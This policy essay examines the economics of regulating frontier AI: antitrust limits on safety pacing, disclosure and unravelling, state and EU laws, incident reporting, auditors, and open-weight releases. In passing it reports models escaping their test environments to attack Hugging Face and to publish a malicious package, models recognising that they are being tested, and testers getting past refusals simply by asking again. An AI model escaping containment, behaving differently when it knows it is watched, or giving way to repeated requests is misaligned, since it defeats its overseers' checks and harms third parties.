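American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit output or slow product development, and people who lose money from such an agreement can sue for three times their loss. Amodei therefore asked the government in September for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one.

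Six days after Amodei's essay, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They argue that the executives' public replies amounted to an agreement to progress more slowly than competition would require, which would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They also cite the employees' letter from July. They don't object to a company slowing down alone, or to companies asking Congress for rules.

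The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement, and four executives publicly praising the same idea have not necessarily made one. If the court does find an agreement, good intentions will probably not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, since Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

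Most antitrust experts who answered a question for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special exemption for safety cooperation between AI developers. The most common view was that existing law could handle genuine safety cooperation, but that guidance from the agencies would help. For example, the Justice Department can tell companies in a "business review letter" whether it intends to challenge a plan. One expert thought that developers had already shown that their incentives were inadequate, and preferred regulation in advance. At least one would accept an exemption, and another warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests.

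An antitrust exemption has little support in Washington. Some senators tried to add one to a defense bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. The Trump administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao 2026) calls the request a "ruse" and proposes a structure for safety talks without an exemption.

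Two cases show what to look for in such talks. In 1980 makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of an influential American fire-safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against plastic conduit, and won by 394 votes to 390. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint research programme on exhaust pollution to delay pollution controls, by agreeing that none would install them before the others. The carmakers settled without a trial.

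A safety agreement should therefore set a minimum that any member can exceed and that a newcomer can meet without the incumbents' permission. Someone other than the members should decide whether a developer meets it. If the members agree that test machines must have no route to the internet, each can still release models whenever it likes, and customers lose almost nothing. An agreement on release dates, by contrast, restricts what customers want and is hard to distinguish from a cartel by its terms alone.

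Pacing is an agreement of this second type, so it is justified only if it prevents more harm than users suffer by waiting. The companies have a stake in the answer, and after *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* a court would probably refuse to make that comparison. Congress can make it, and developers who obey a law requiring them to wait are not conspiring. Meanwhile, developers can agree on containment, monitoring and incident reports with at most a letter from the Justice Department.

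## Can outsiders find out what a model can do?

Anyone who wants to insure a developer, sue it or hold it to a safety agreement needs to know something about its models, and the developer usually knows more. In George Akerlof's model of the used-car market, sellers know more than buyers, and this prevents worthwhile sales. A hospital choosing an AI model could face the same problem. If it can't tell which models make up facts, it will pay the same for all of them, and a developer that spent extra on accuracy won't recover the money.

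### When silence counts as bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that good sellers can often escape this trap by proving their quality. Suppose four developers sell models that would be worth $10 million, $8 million, $6 million and $4 million a year to a hospital chain. The chain can't tell them apart, so it offers the average, $7 million. The developer of the best model then publishes test results that anyone can check, and charges $10 million. The remaining three models are worth $6 million on average, so the developer of the $8 million model gains by publishing too. The average then falls to $5 million, and the developer of the $6 million model also publishes. The chain can now infer that the only developer that hasn't published has the worst model.

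Economists call this *unravelling*. When it works, buyers learn what they need without a law requiring disclosure. It stops early if disclosure is expensive. If publishing costs $1.5 million, the two best developers still publish, but the third stays silent because it would get $5 million that way and only $4.5 million, after the cost, by publishing.

Buyers also infer less from a seller's silence than the theory assumes. The economist Alan Mathios studied American salad dressings before and after a 1990s law required nutrition labels. Before the law, makers of low-fat dressings usually printed the fat content, and most makers of fattier ones did not. The fattiest dressings lost market share after the law took effect, so some shoppers had evidently not guessed what a missing label meant.

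### Does this work for frontier models?

Unravelling requires claims that outsiders can check easily, sellers who know the quality of what they sell, and buyers who care about that quality. These conditions hold fairly well for the usefulness of frontier models but badly for their danger.

A bank can check whether a model reads invoices accurately by trying it on last year's invoices, and independent testers do similar work for everyone. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test made of abstract puzzles, confirmed that a preview of OpenAI's o3 had scored a record 75.7 percent. When OpenAI released o3 the following April, the foundation tested it again and got 53 percent at the medium setting, because the released model was a different version. That same month, a specially tuned version of Meta's Llama 4 ranked second on a popular chatbot leaderboard while the version Meta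 had released came 32nd, and outsiders caught both discrepancies within weeks.

It is harder to check whether a model is dangerous. A tester can show that a model can do something by getting it to succeed once, but to show that it can't, every attempt has to fail, including those a more skilled tester might have thought of. Several developers' system cards, the reports published with new models, also say that models sometimes show signs of recognising a test, which makes good behaviour during testing less reassuring.

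Access is the other obstacle. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) reports that the U.S. Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, found DeepSeek's models far more vulnerable to hijacking than similar American ones. CAISI didn't need DeepSeek's permission to test them because DeepSeek publishes its weights. Testing a closed model thoroughly requires the developer's cooperation, and outsiders may not know a model exists if the developer uses it only internally.

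The second condition fails when some developers have not run the relevant tests, because outsiders can't tell whether a silent developer has bad results or none. Suppose a model is worth $10 million to a customer if it is safe and $4 million if it isn't, with even odds, and only half of all developers have tested theirs. Those with good results publish them. The silent group contains untested models, worth $7 million on average, and half as many models with bad results. A silent model is therefore worth $6 million on average, so a developer with a bad result gains $2 million by not publishing it.

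Forcing developers to publish whatever test results they have could make this worse. If a developer may hide a bad result, testing gives it an even chance of $10 million or $6 million, which averages $8 million, while not testing brings $6 million. If it must publish, testing brings either $10 million or $4 million, which averages $7 million. Customers would also pay $7 million for an untested model, since they would know its developer wasn't hiding a bad result. The developer would then have no reason to pay for tests. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite made this argument in 1985, and it implies that a disclosure law also needs a duty to test.

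On the third condition, customers care much more about whether a model gives them wrong answers than about whether it would help a stranger make a virus, and they pay nothing extra for a model that wouldn't help.

### What companies publish

There is some evidence that developers disclose more when their buyers ask. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they make public, including their training data sources, energy use and risk testing. IBM scored 95, and the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses. xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

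OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Meta all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one. Wan and colleagues don't expect market forces to improve transparency on many of the most opaque topics, such as training data and computing power.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Part of the fall is probably because the team rewrote many of the questions, but some companies also disclosed less. In 2024, AI21 Labs published how much computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it didn't. Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

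The index is weak evidence about dangerous capabilities, since many of its questions concern labour, energy or data. Its scores also reflect paperwork, because companies that prepared their own reports for the researchers scored considerably higher. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, found in 2025 that only three of seven leading companies reported substantive tests for abilities that could help with biological or cyber terrorism. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, cites this finding as a reason to doubt that the measures most governments agree on are enough. In July 2026, Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* described another outside review, which found that leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols.

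There is no sign that customers treat the four silent companies as the most dangerous and go elsewhere, as they would if unravelling worked for danger.

### Customers, strangers and developers themselves

Whether hidden information is a market failure depends on who lacks it. Customers who overestimate a model waste money on it, but they can run a trial, read independent tests, write guarantees into the contract or cancel the subscription. Businesses that buy AI also have more bargaining power than most car buyers, and American law already forbids deceptive advertising. A new rule for training would add little protection for these customers.

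People whom a model might injure are in a much worse position. CSIS notes that when Anthropic began a restricted release of its Mythos model in April 2026, the model could reportedly find thousands of flaws in major operating systems on its own. Suppose a developer has such a model and 10,000 companies could learn of it a month early. Each might spend $20,000 on urgent repairs and avoid $50,000 of expected damage, for a total net gain of $300 million. The developer would receive none of that. The companies would pay for the warning, but they don't know which developer has such a model.

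This is a missing trade of the kind a strict test looks for. It also weakens liability, because victims who don't know what a model can do will struggle to trace an attack to it. The gap matters only where the developer would otherwise stay silent. A duty to warn would change nothing for a developer that behaves as Anthropic did when it announced what Mythos could do.

Sometimes the developer doesn't know either. OpenAI's models escaped from their test through a flaw the software's maker had not discovered, so before July 2026 no disclosure law could have made anyone reveal it. Economists wouldn't call this an information asymmetry, because nobody knows more than anybody else. The remedy is research into better ways of testing models, which are a public good. Once one laboratory publishes a good test, its rivals can use it for free, so each has a reason to let another pay to develop it. Governments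 can fund the work, as the United States does at CAISI and Britain does at its AI Security Institute.

In practice the boundary is blurred, because a developer that loses money from bad news about its model may choose not to look for it. Subsidised research won't help unless someone uses it to test the model in question, and often only the developer can.

### What three laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and large developers must register with the state by then. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reported that registration opened on 10 November. A week later the state's attorney general announced an enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates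 AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. A voluntary code of practice explains in detail how to meet them. Under the act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power to fine these developers in August 2026.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
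| Status in December 2026 | In force | In force from 1 January 2027 | Act in force, code voluntary |
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | More than 10²⁵ operations, or chosen by the EU's AI Office |
| Developers with the full duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | Annual revenue above $500 million | Any size |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
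| Outside testing | Optional, but developers must say whether they used it | Optional, but developers must say whether they used it | Expected, with exceptions |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American laws in the table are not fully settled. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the White House has asked Congress for a national law that would override them.

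Outsiders also have difficulty telling which models the laws cover, because developers rarely publish how much computing power they use. This was one of the most opaque topics in the transparency index. In May 2026, Epoch AI's estimates put three models above the American threshold and about fifteen between the European and American thresholds, according to CSIS.

Under SB 53, a large developer chooses its own safety standards, publishes them in a framework and then has to follow them. It can still change the framework, even to drop a promise, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within thirty days. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model.

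Leading developers would do much of this without the laws. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's guide to a similar law in Illinois, points out that developers can satisfy many of the disclosure rules with the system cards they already publish. CSIS finds that state bills generally passed if they mirrored industry practice and failed if they were stricter. The laws mainly change the behaviour of companies that would otherwise publish nothing or would like to stop publishing.

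### An incident that nobody had to report

Incident reports could provide information that developers don't already publish, but California's SB 53 requires them only if an incident causes death, bodily injury or a catastrophe, or if a model deceives people in a way that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage.

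The attack on Hugging Face was far smaller, and California said that it fell below the reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later. SB 53 does cover internal use in other ways. A large developer must explain how it deals with models that might evade its controls, and must regularly send the state summaries of the risks. The law therefore entitled officials to risk summaries but not to a report of the attack.

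In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), the company wanted the law to cover models in training and evaluation, and to make developers watch for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. These changes would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but might miss Anthropic's case of a model that published a malicious software package, if the package took no confidential data.

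New York's 72-hour deadline won't fix this unless the state defines an incident more broadly than California does. The EU code has a separate five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, a category that seems much closer to what happened in July. But the AI Act regulates models that developers place on the European market, and it is less clear how it treats a prototype that no customer will ever use.

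Lowering the threshold for reporting would cost little. If developers filed 200 extra reports a year and each took $50,000 of staff time, the total would be $10 million. The reports would pay for themselves if they cut the yearly chance of an attack like NotPetya, which cost about $10 billion, by a tenth of a percentage point. Aviation, Cochrane's example of learning from accidents, also relies heavily on small incidents. Since 1976, American pilots have sent confidential reports of near misses to a NASA system, and regulators usually waive penalties for pilots who report an unintentional violation.

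Confidentiality matters for AI developers too, because American fines are tiny compared with the losses bad news can cause. If an incident took a thousandth of a percent off Anthropic's $1.75 trillion value, its owners would lose $17.5 million, more than five times New York's largest fine, so a purely selfish company would keep quiet. California and New York reduce this risk by exempting incident reports from their public-records laws. The largest European fine is a much stronger deterrent, at $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in annual sales.

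Secret reports don't reach the people in danger. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the reporting part of the RAISE Act, lets officials pass a report to other agencies but doesn't require anyone to tell the victim. From 2028, state officials must send the governor and legislative leaders an annual summary with the names removed. That may help lawmakers judge the risk, but a company needs to know the same week if a model has entered its database. A duty to notify victims would warn them directly at little cost.

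New York requires every developer of a frontier model to report incidents, but the attorney general can seek fines only from large developers (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*, 2026). The section also gives victims no right to sue over a violation.

### Protecting the people who already know

A developer's own staff learn about problems earlier and at lower cost than any inspector could, but they can lose a lot by reporting them. Suppose an engineer holds $5 million in shares that she would forfeit if dismissed, and she thinks there is an even chance the company would dismiss her for reporting a hazard. Reporting carries an expected loss of $2.5 million for her, and she gains nothing from preventing the $100 million of damage that the hazard threatens to do to strangers. Protection against retaliation removes most of that expected loss without requiring any official to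 understand the model.

SB 53 protects whistleblowers only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards that critics wanted. An engineer who maintains the test machines might be the first to see a model reach the internet, but might well fall outside the definition. New York's legislators removed whistleblower protection from the RAISE Act, which CSIS called a missed opportunity. The case for covering every employee is strong, since a wider definition adds almost no burden unless people use it.

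For SB 53 to protect an employee, she also needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. If she sees a modest security failure, she has to judge whether it could lead to 50 deaths before she knows whether the law protects her.

### Who checks the developer?

The most common complaint about SB 53 is that nobody checks whether developers follow their own frameworks. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, predicted that enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. California legislators added an outside audit requirement in July 2025 and then removed it. New York also added and then removed one, and *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights,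 attributes the removal to months of negotiation under heavy industry influence.

The complaint is right about the text, though a developer that makes a false statement risks a fine. Defenders see SB 53 as a first step. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes the law as a way to produce the evidence that later rules will need, and wants California to build up outside evaluation and make sure the government learns of serious incidents. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the generally pro-market American Enterprise Institute, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than detailed rules. The case for the law as a first step is persuasive only if the evidence is accurate, and developers supply nearly all of it.

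Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which takes effect in January 2027 and requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. The developer must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days and give the full version to the state. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and its own framework, so a company with weak standards can pass. Akerman, another law firm, compares the approach to securities law, which requires companies to tell the truth about an investment and leaves buyers to decide whether it is a good one. But people endangered by a model can't opt out of the risk the way an investor can decline to buy shares.

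Testing the model itself is more useful to that person than auditing paperwork. CAISI now has voluntary agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The EU code expects outside testing unless a similar model has already proved safe or the developer can't find qualified experts. Both arrangements focus on models that developers intend to release, but the July attack came from a test of a model that OpenAI didn't intend to release.

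### The credit-rating problem

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, want private firms to do the checking. They argue that legislatures lack the skill to turn their goals into technical requirements, and that leaving the job to industry hands public decisions to private companies. In a regulatory market, the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators, which compete to achieve them. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which such a system would regulate.

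Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, criticises a voluntary scheme in which developers that pass a licensed verifier's checks might gain some protection from lawsuits. Developers would pay the verifiers, much as banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. A federal commission later found that 83 percent of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were eventually downgraded.

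Developers have an incentive to choose lenient verifiers. Suppose a developer has a hidden problem that would cost $100 million to fix. A strict verifier has an 80 percent chance of finding it, and a lenient one has a 20 percent chance. Choosing the lenient verifier saves the developer $60 million on average, so it can afford to pay that verifier more. The lenient certificate would be worth even more if it also protected the developer from lawsuits.

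An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that the problem comes from how developers would choose and pay their verifiers, and that governments can correct it. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported that a plant met the legal limit when it didn't. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to change the system for some of 473 plants. The regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and checked some of their readings. The auditors became about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

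Illinois forbids certain conflicts of interest but lets each developer choose and pay its auditor. Assigning auditors from an approved list would cost the state little. Checking auditors' work is harder for AI than for smoke, because an inspector can measure a chimney's smoke again, but nobody can reliably repeat a measurement of a model's dangers. Officials could instead hide flaws in models, give those models to auditors, and withdraw the licence of any auditor that repeatedly missed the flaws.

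Stout also objects that licences, access to confidential systems and the power to withdraw certificates all require the state, so private verification only reorganises government oversight. That is true, but a government that can't hire enough engineers may still supervise private verifiers that can. Stout would rather monitor access to the most sensitive capabilities, for example by making providers identify certain customers, much as banks do. This is a suitable way to deal with criminals who misuse a model that the developer still controls. It would not help with a model that escapes during testing, because no customer is involved.

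### Letting developers choose their own scrutiny

In *The Economics of Regulating AI*, the Harvard economist Roland Fryer draws a different lesson from the same asymmetry. He argues that regulators can't see a company's true costs, motives or daily behaviour, and that companies know this and act strategically. He says legal risk has led companies he works with to drop hiring algorithms that were fairer than human judgment. That example concerns hiring law, so it is little evidence about frontier training. He also cites European fines of up to 7 percent of revenue, but that maximum applies to banned uses of AI, not to general-purpose models.

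His remedy is for a regulator to offer every company the same menu of options, designed so that safe and risky companies prefer different ones. Each company then reveals its type by choosing. For example, a company could either let an auditor inspect it and otherwise face light rules, or disclose nothing and pay for all the harm it causes.

Suppose a safe developer has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $1 billion accident and a risky one has a 10 percent chance. The auditor costs $5 million, catches 90 percent of risky developers and wrongly fails 1 percent of safe ones. A developer that fails the audit loses $200 million.

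| | Cost of the audit track | Cost of the liability track | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | $7m | $10m | Audit |
| Risky developer | $185m | $100m | Liability |

The regulator learns which developer is risky without investigating either in advance. But risky developers would choose the audit track too if the auditor caught fewer than 47.5 percent of them, so a menu doesn't remove the need for verification.

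It also works only if developers can pay. If each had only $500 million, the liability track would cost the safe developer $5 million instead of $10 million, so it would choose that track too. Both developers would then avoid the auditor, and the regulator would learn nothing.

An overconfident developer causes a different problem. It mistakenly thinks it is safe and chooses the audit track, so its choice reveals only what it believes. The menu still works fairly well here, because the auditor has a 90 percent chance of correcting the mistake.

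The menu's greatest weakness is that, when it works as intended, the risky developer ends up on the track without inspections, where the only restraint is the prospect of paying for an accident afterward. That is acceptable for harms that a company can pay for and victims can recover from. But when the possible harm is a $5 trillion attack, the developer that most needs inspection is exempt from it. A regulator could keep the menu for smaller harms and require developers on both tracks to accept outside tests for the few capabilities that could cause a catastrophe.

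## Do open-weight releases impose costs on others?

An auditor, an insurer or a court can press a developer to fix a dangerous model because the developer still controls it. A developer that publishes the weights gives up that control for good, since it can't recall the copies or stop people from training away the safeguards. Sometimes no training is necessary. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave hacking tasks to DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, the model occasionally refused, and the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

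The developer also captures little of the benefit of a published model. It may gain fame, recruits and customers for its paid service, but a hospital that runs the model on its own computers pays it nothing. An open-weight release therefore has an external benefit as well as an external cost, and finding out which is larger requires measuring both.

Suppose a developer would lose $50 million in subscriptions by publishing the weights of a translation model. The release would be worth $400 million to users, including savings, and would help fraudsters do $10 million of damage. Publishing would bring society a net gain of $340 million, but the developer doesn't publish because it would lose money. Now suppose another developer expects to gain $50 million by publishing a coding model that would be worth $400 million to users and would help criminals do $2 billion of damage. It publishes, and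 society loses $1.55 billion. Both decisions are market failures. A rule that discouraged every open-weight release would prevent the harmful coding release, but it would also make failures like the unpublished translation model more common.

### Measuring what a release adds

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for measuring a release's marginal risk by comparing the release with closed models and with older tools such as search engines.

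*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists six steps for assessing the risk that a published model adds. For emails that trick office workers into revealing their passwords, the analyst first states the threat, which is a fraudster writing the emails with a published model. The second step is to assess the risk that exists without open models, since fraudsters already write such emails by hand, and the third is to assess existing defences, such as spam filters. The analyst then measures what the published model adds, for instance how many more workers fall for the emails. The fifth step is to ask how hard it would be to defend against that added risk, and the sixth is to state the assumptions and uncertainties behind the answer.

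Kapoor and colleagues concluded that people disagreed about open models partly because their studies covered different steps of risk assessment. They judged the research of the time too limited to measure the marginal risk of cyberattacks and biological weapons.

Comparing each release only with the best open model before it can understate the harm from a series of releases by different developers. If each new open model makes criminals 10 percent more productive than the previous best one did, each release looks nearly harmless, but after ten releases criminals are 2.6 times as productive. An analyst can avoid this error by comparing each release both with the best model already available for download and with the tools available at a fixed date.

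### How long do defenders have?

The strongest models are usually closed, and their developers can monitor them for abuse. The lag between closed and open models is therefore roughly the time defenders have to prepare before a capability becomes available without such monitoring.

Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures the time from the day a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on a general index to the day the open model's weights were published. Epoch AI makes a similar comparison with its own index. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 tests, eight of which have questions that the public can't see. AISI measured only hacking ability.

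| Measured by | What was compared | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot, when its weights came out | 64 days |
| Raschka | Ergo, from Amazon, when its weights came out | 175 days |
| Epoch AI | Leading open models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with public questions | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with private questions | 8–10 months |
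| AISI | Hacking, open models released from January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI | Hacking, two leading open models of 2026 | 4–7 months |

The longer lag on private questions suggests that some open models do well on public tests partly because similar questions were in their training data. If so, the real lag is longer than the headline figures. Closed developers also have stronger models that they haven't released, so open models are further behind the best systems overall than behind the best ones customers can buy. The lag behind models that customers can buy matters more to a defender trying to find and repair flaws. For hacking, a window of four to seven months is a reasonable estimate, and it was longer a year earlier.

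### Hacking with published weights

Criminals and spies broke into computers long before AI, and they have misused closed models too. A rule on release is justified only if published weights make the problem worse.

The best-documented campaign came to light in August 2026. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat-research team, could read the attacker's files because the AI agent running the attacks had accidentally put its home directory online. The attacker, a Chinese speaker, had connected DeepSeek's model to software that let it act with little human help. The agent went after 460 targets and obtained login cookies from three compromised systems, according to IANS's *Threat Actor Uses DeepSeek to Launch Autonomous Cyberattack Campaign* (2026). Forkast reports that the attacker had also tried Claude Code, but that Western providers' controls blocked the attacks.

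This is good evidence that attackers look for the least guarded model, but weak evidence against publishing weights. The attacker used DeepSeek's own online service, so DeepSeek could have monitored the account and closed it. If DeepSeek had kept its weights secret but policed its customers no better, its service would have been just as useful to this attacker.

Other attacks are also hard to attribute to published weights. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) describes a campaign in which Chinese hackers used a DeepSeek model together with Claude Code, a closed product, to break into government systems in Thailand and Afghanistan. In Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026), the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 said that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using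 AI. But its researchers could not always tell which model a group had used, and comparing the number of attacks before and after doesn't establish that AI caused the increase.

Controlled tests have measured the cyberattack ability of models that anyone can download. In July 2026, British and American government testers compared Kimi K3, K3.1 Pro's predecessor, with leading American models. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that K3 scored 32.2 percent and the American models averaged 76.2 percent. In October, the security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three at least once, Irregular's best recorded result for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers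 say* (2026).

Open models' hacking ability then rose quickly. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro was the first open model to do about as well as Anthropic's June 2026 model on three simulated networks. Neither model got through AISI's hardest network. AISI's earlier simulations had no security staff defending them, so a good result there doesn't mean that a model would succeed against a well-defended company.

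Defenders can permanently repair a software flaw, which makes hacking easier to defend against than many threats. But the repair can reveal the flaw to attackers. Firefox's developers publish code changes before users receive the update, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Nearly any criminal can afford that, so the useful response is to deliver updates faster.

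Published weights meet some requirements of a strict test, since the victims are identifiable and the developer doesn't pay for their losses. But the amount of harm the weights add is unknown, because the documented attackers used hosted services. That may change, since K3.1 Pro is much more capable than the models used in those campaigns.

### Biology, where the loss is larger and the evidence thinner

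In biology, the concern is that an open-weight model could help someone who wants to start an epidemic but lacks some of the skill. No one has publicly documented such an attack with an open-weight model, so the evidence comes from tests. AI models now outperform experts with doctorates at writing laboratory procedures and at troubleshooting, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. OpenAI's o3 had beaten most virologists at troubleshooting by April 2025. Even if open models lag by ten months, they would have reached that level by about February 2026, although the lag in biology may differ from the lag in general ability.

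An article in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism published at West Point, separates the question of whether a model contains dangerous knowledge from whether it will provide it to a terrorist. The article predicts that all frontier models will eventually have enough knowledge to help terrorists if they have no guardrails. A closed model's guardrails can hold, but anyone running published weights can remove them, so releasing the weights mainly adds the help that a closed model's filters would have blocked.

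The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues bears on open-weight releases because its participants used models without filters. Its estimates of how much models help are well below the specialists' forecast that AI could increase the risk of a major epidemic fivefold.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the choice between these figures. Suppose a developer publishes a model with new biological abilities three months before anyone else would, and users gain $1 billion from it in that time. Suppose also that the yearly chance of an epidemic costing $1.3 trillion starts at 0.3 percent, as in the specialists' forecast.

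| Factor by which the model multiplies the yearly risk | Source of the factor | Extra expected harm in three months | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No effect | $0 | $1.0bn gain |
| 1.4 | Trial, central estimate | $0.4bn | $0.6bn gain |
| 2.6 | Trial, upper estimate | $1.6bn | $0.6bn loss |
| 5 | Specialists' forecast | $3.9bn | $2.9bn loss |

The trial measured novices growing cells and assembling DNA, and the chance of an epidemic need not rise in proportion to their results. If a comparable open model is already available, the extra harm and benefit of a release both shrink towards zero. Even when everyone agrees on the size of the loss, it is uncertain whether the externality is positive or negative. Trials of people with some university training would help settle this.

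Defence is also slower in biology. A software company can release a fix within days, while a vaccine takes months to develop and longer to reach most people. Companies that make DNA to order can screen customers and sequences, which stops some attackers whichever model they used.

### What users gain

Lower prices are the easiest benefit to measure. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. For an older pair, Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the prices were $12.50 and $0.28. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open model three points behind the closed leader on a general index, at 60 percent of the price. Mozilla campaigns for open technology, but its figures come from public indexes and price lists. Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue estimated in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*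 (2025) that users could save about $25 billion a year by switching to open models that would serve them equally well.

Part of such a saving is a transfer. A firm that would have paid Anthropic $15,170 for 1,000 tasks and now pays $6,120 to run GLM-5.2 saves $9,050. Anthropic loses the sale, and to the extent that its price exceeded its costs, its loss offsets the firm's gain. A firm that values the 1,000 tasks at $10,000 would not have bought them from Anthropic, so it gains $3,880 at no one else's expense. Estimates of total savings don't separate these two kinds of firm, so they overstate the external benefit.

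Low prices also benefit criminals. A long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with either Opus model and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model didn't get as far into the network.

Open weights also help people who defend computers. According to Aspen Digital, the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found that GLM-5.2 did well against leading closed models at investigating attacks and finding flaws, at half the cost. A closed model's filters may refuse a defender who is studying malicious code, because the request looks much like a criminal's. A company under attack may also prefer not to send its records to an outside provider. Wei (2026), in the opinion article *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, credits a Chinese model with helping to stop the July attack on Hugging Face. One incident can't show how often this happens,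 but it is an example of a benefit that the model's developer didn't capture.

Open-weight releases let researchers inspect a model's internal workings, which no closed developer allows everyone to do. Some of AISI's own safety research depends on this access. A strict accounting would have to include the value of such research, although nobody has put a convincing dollar figure on it.

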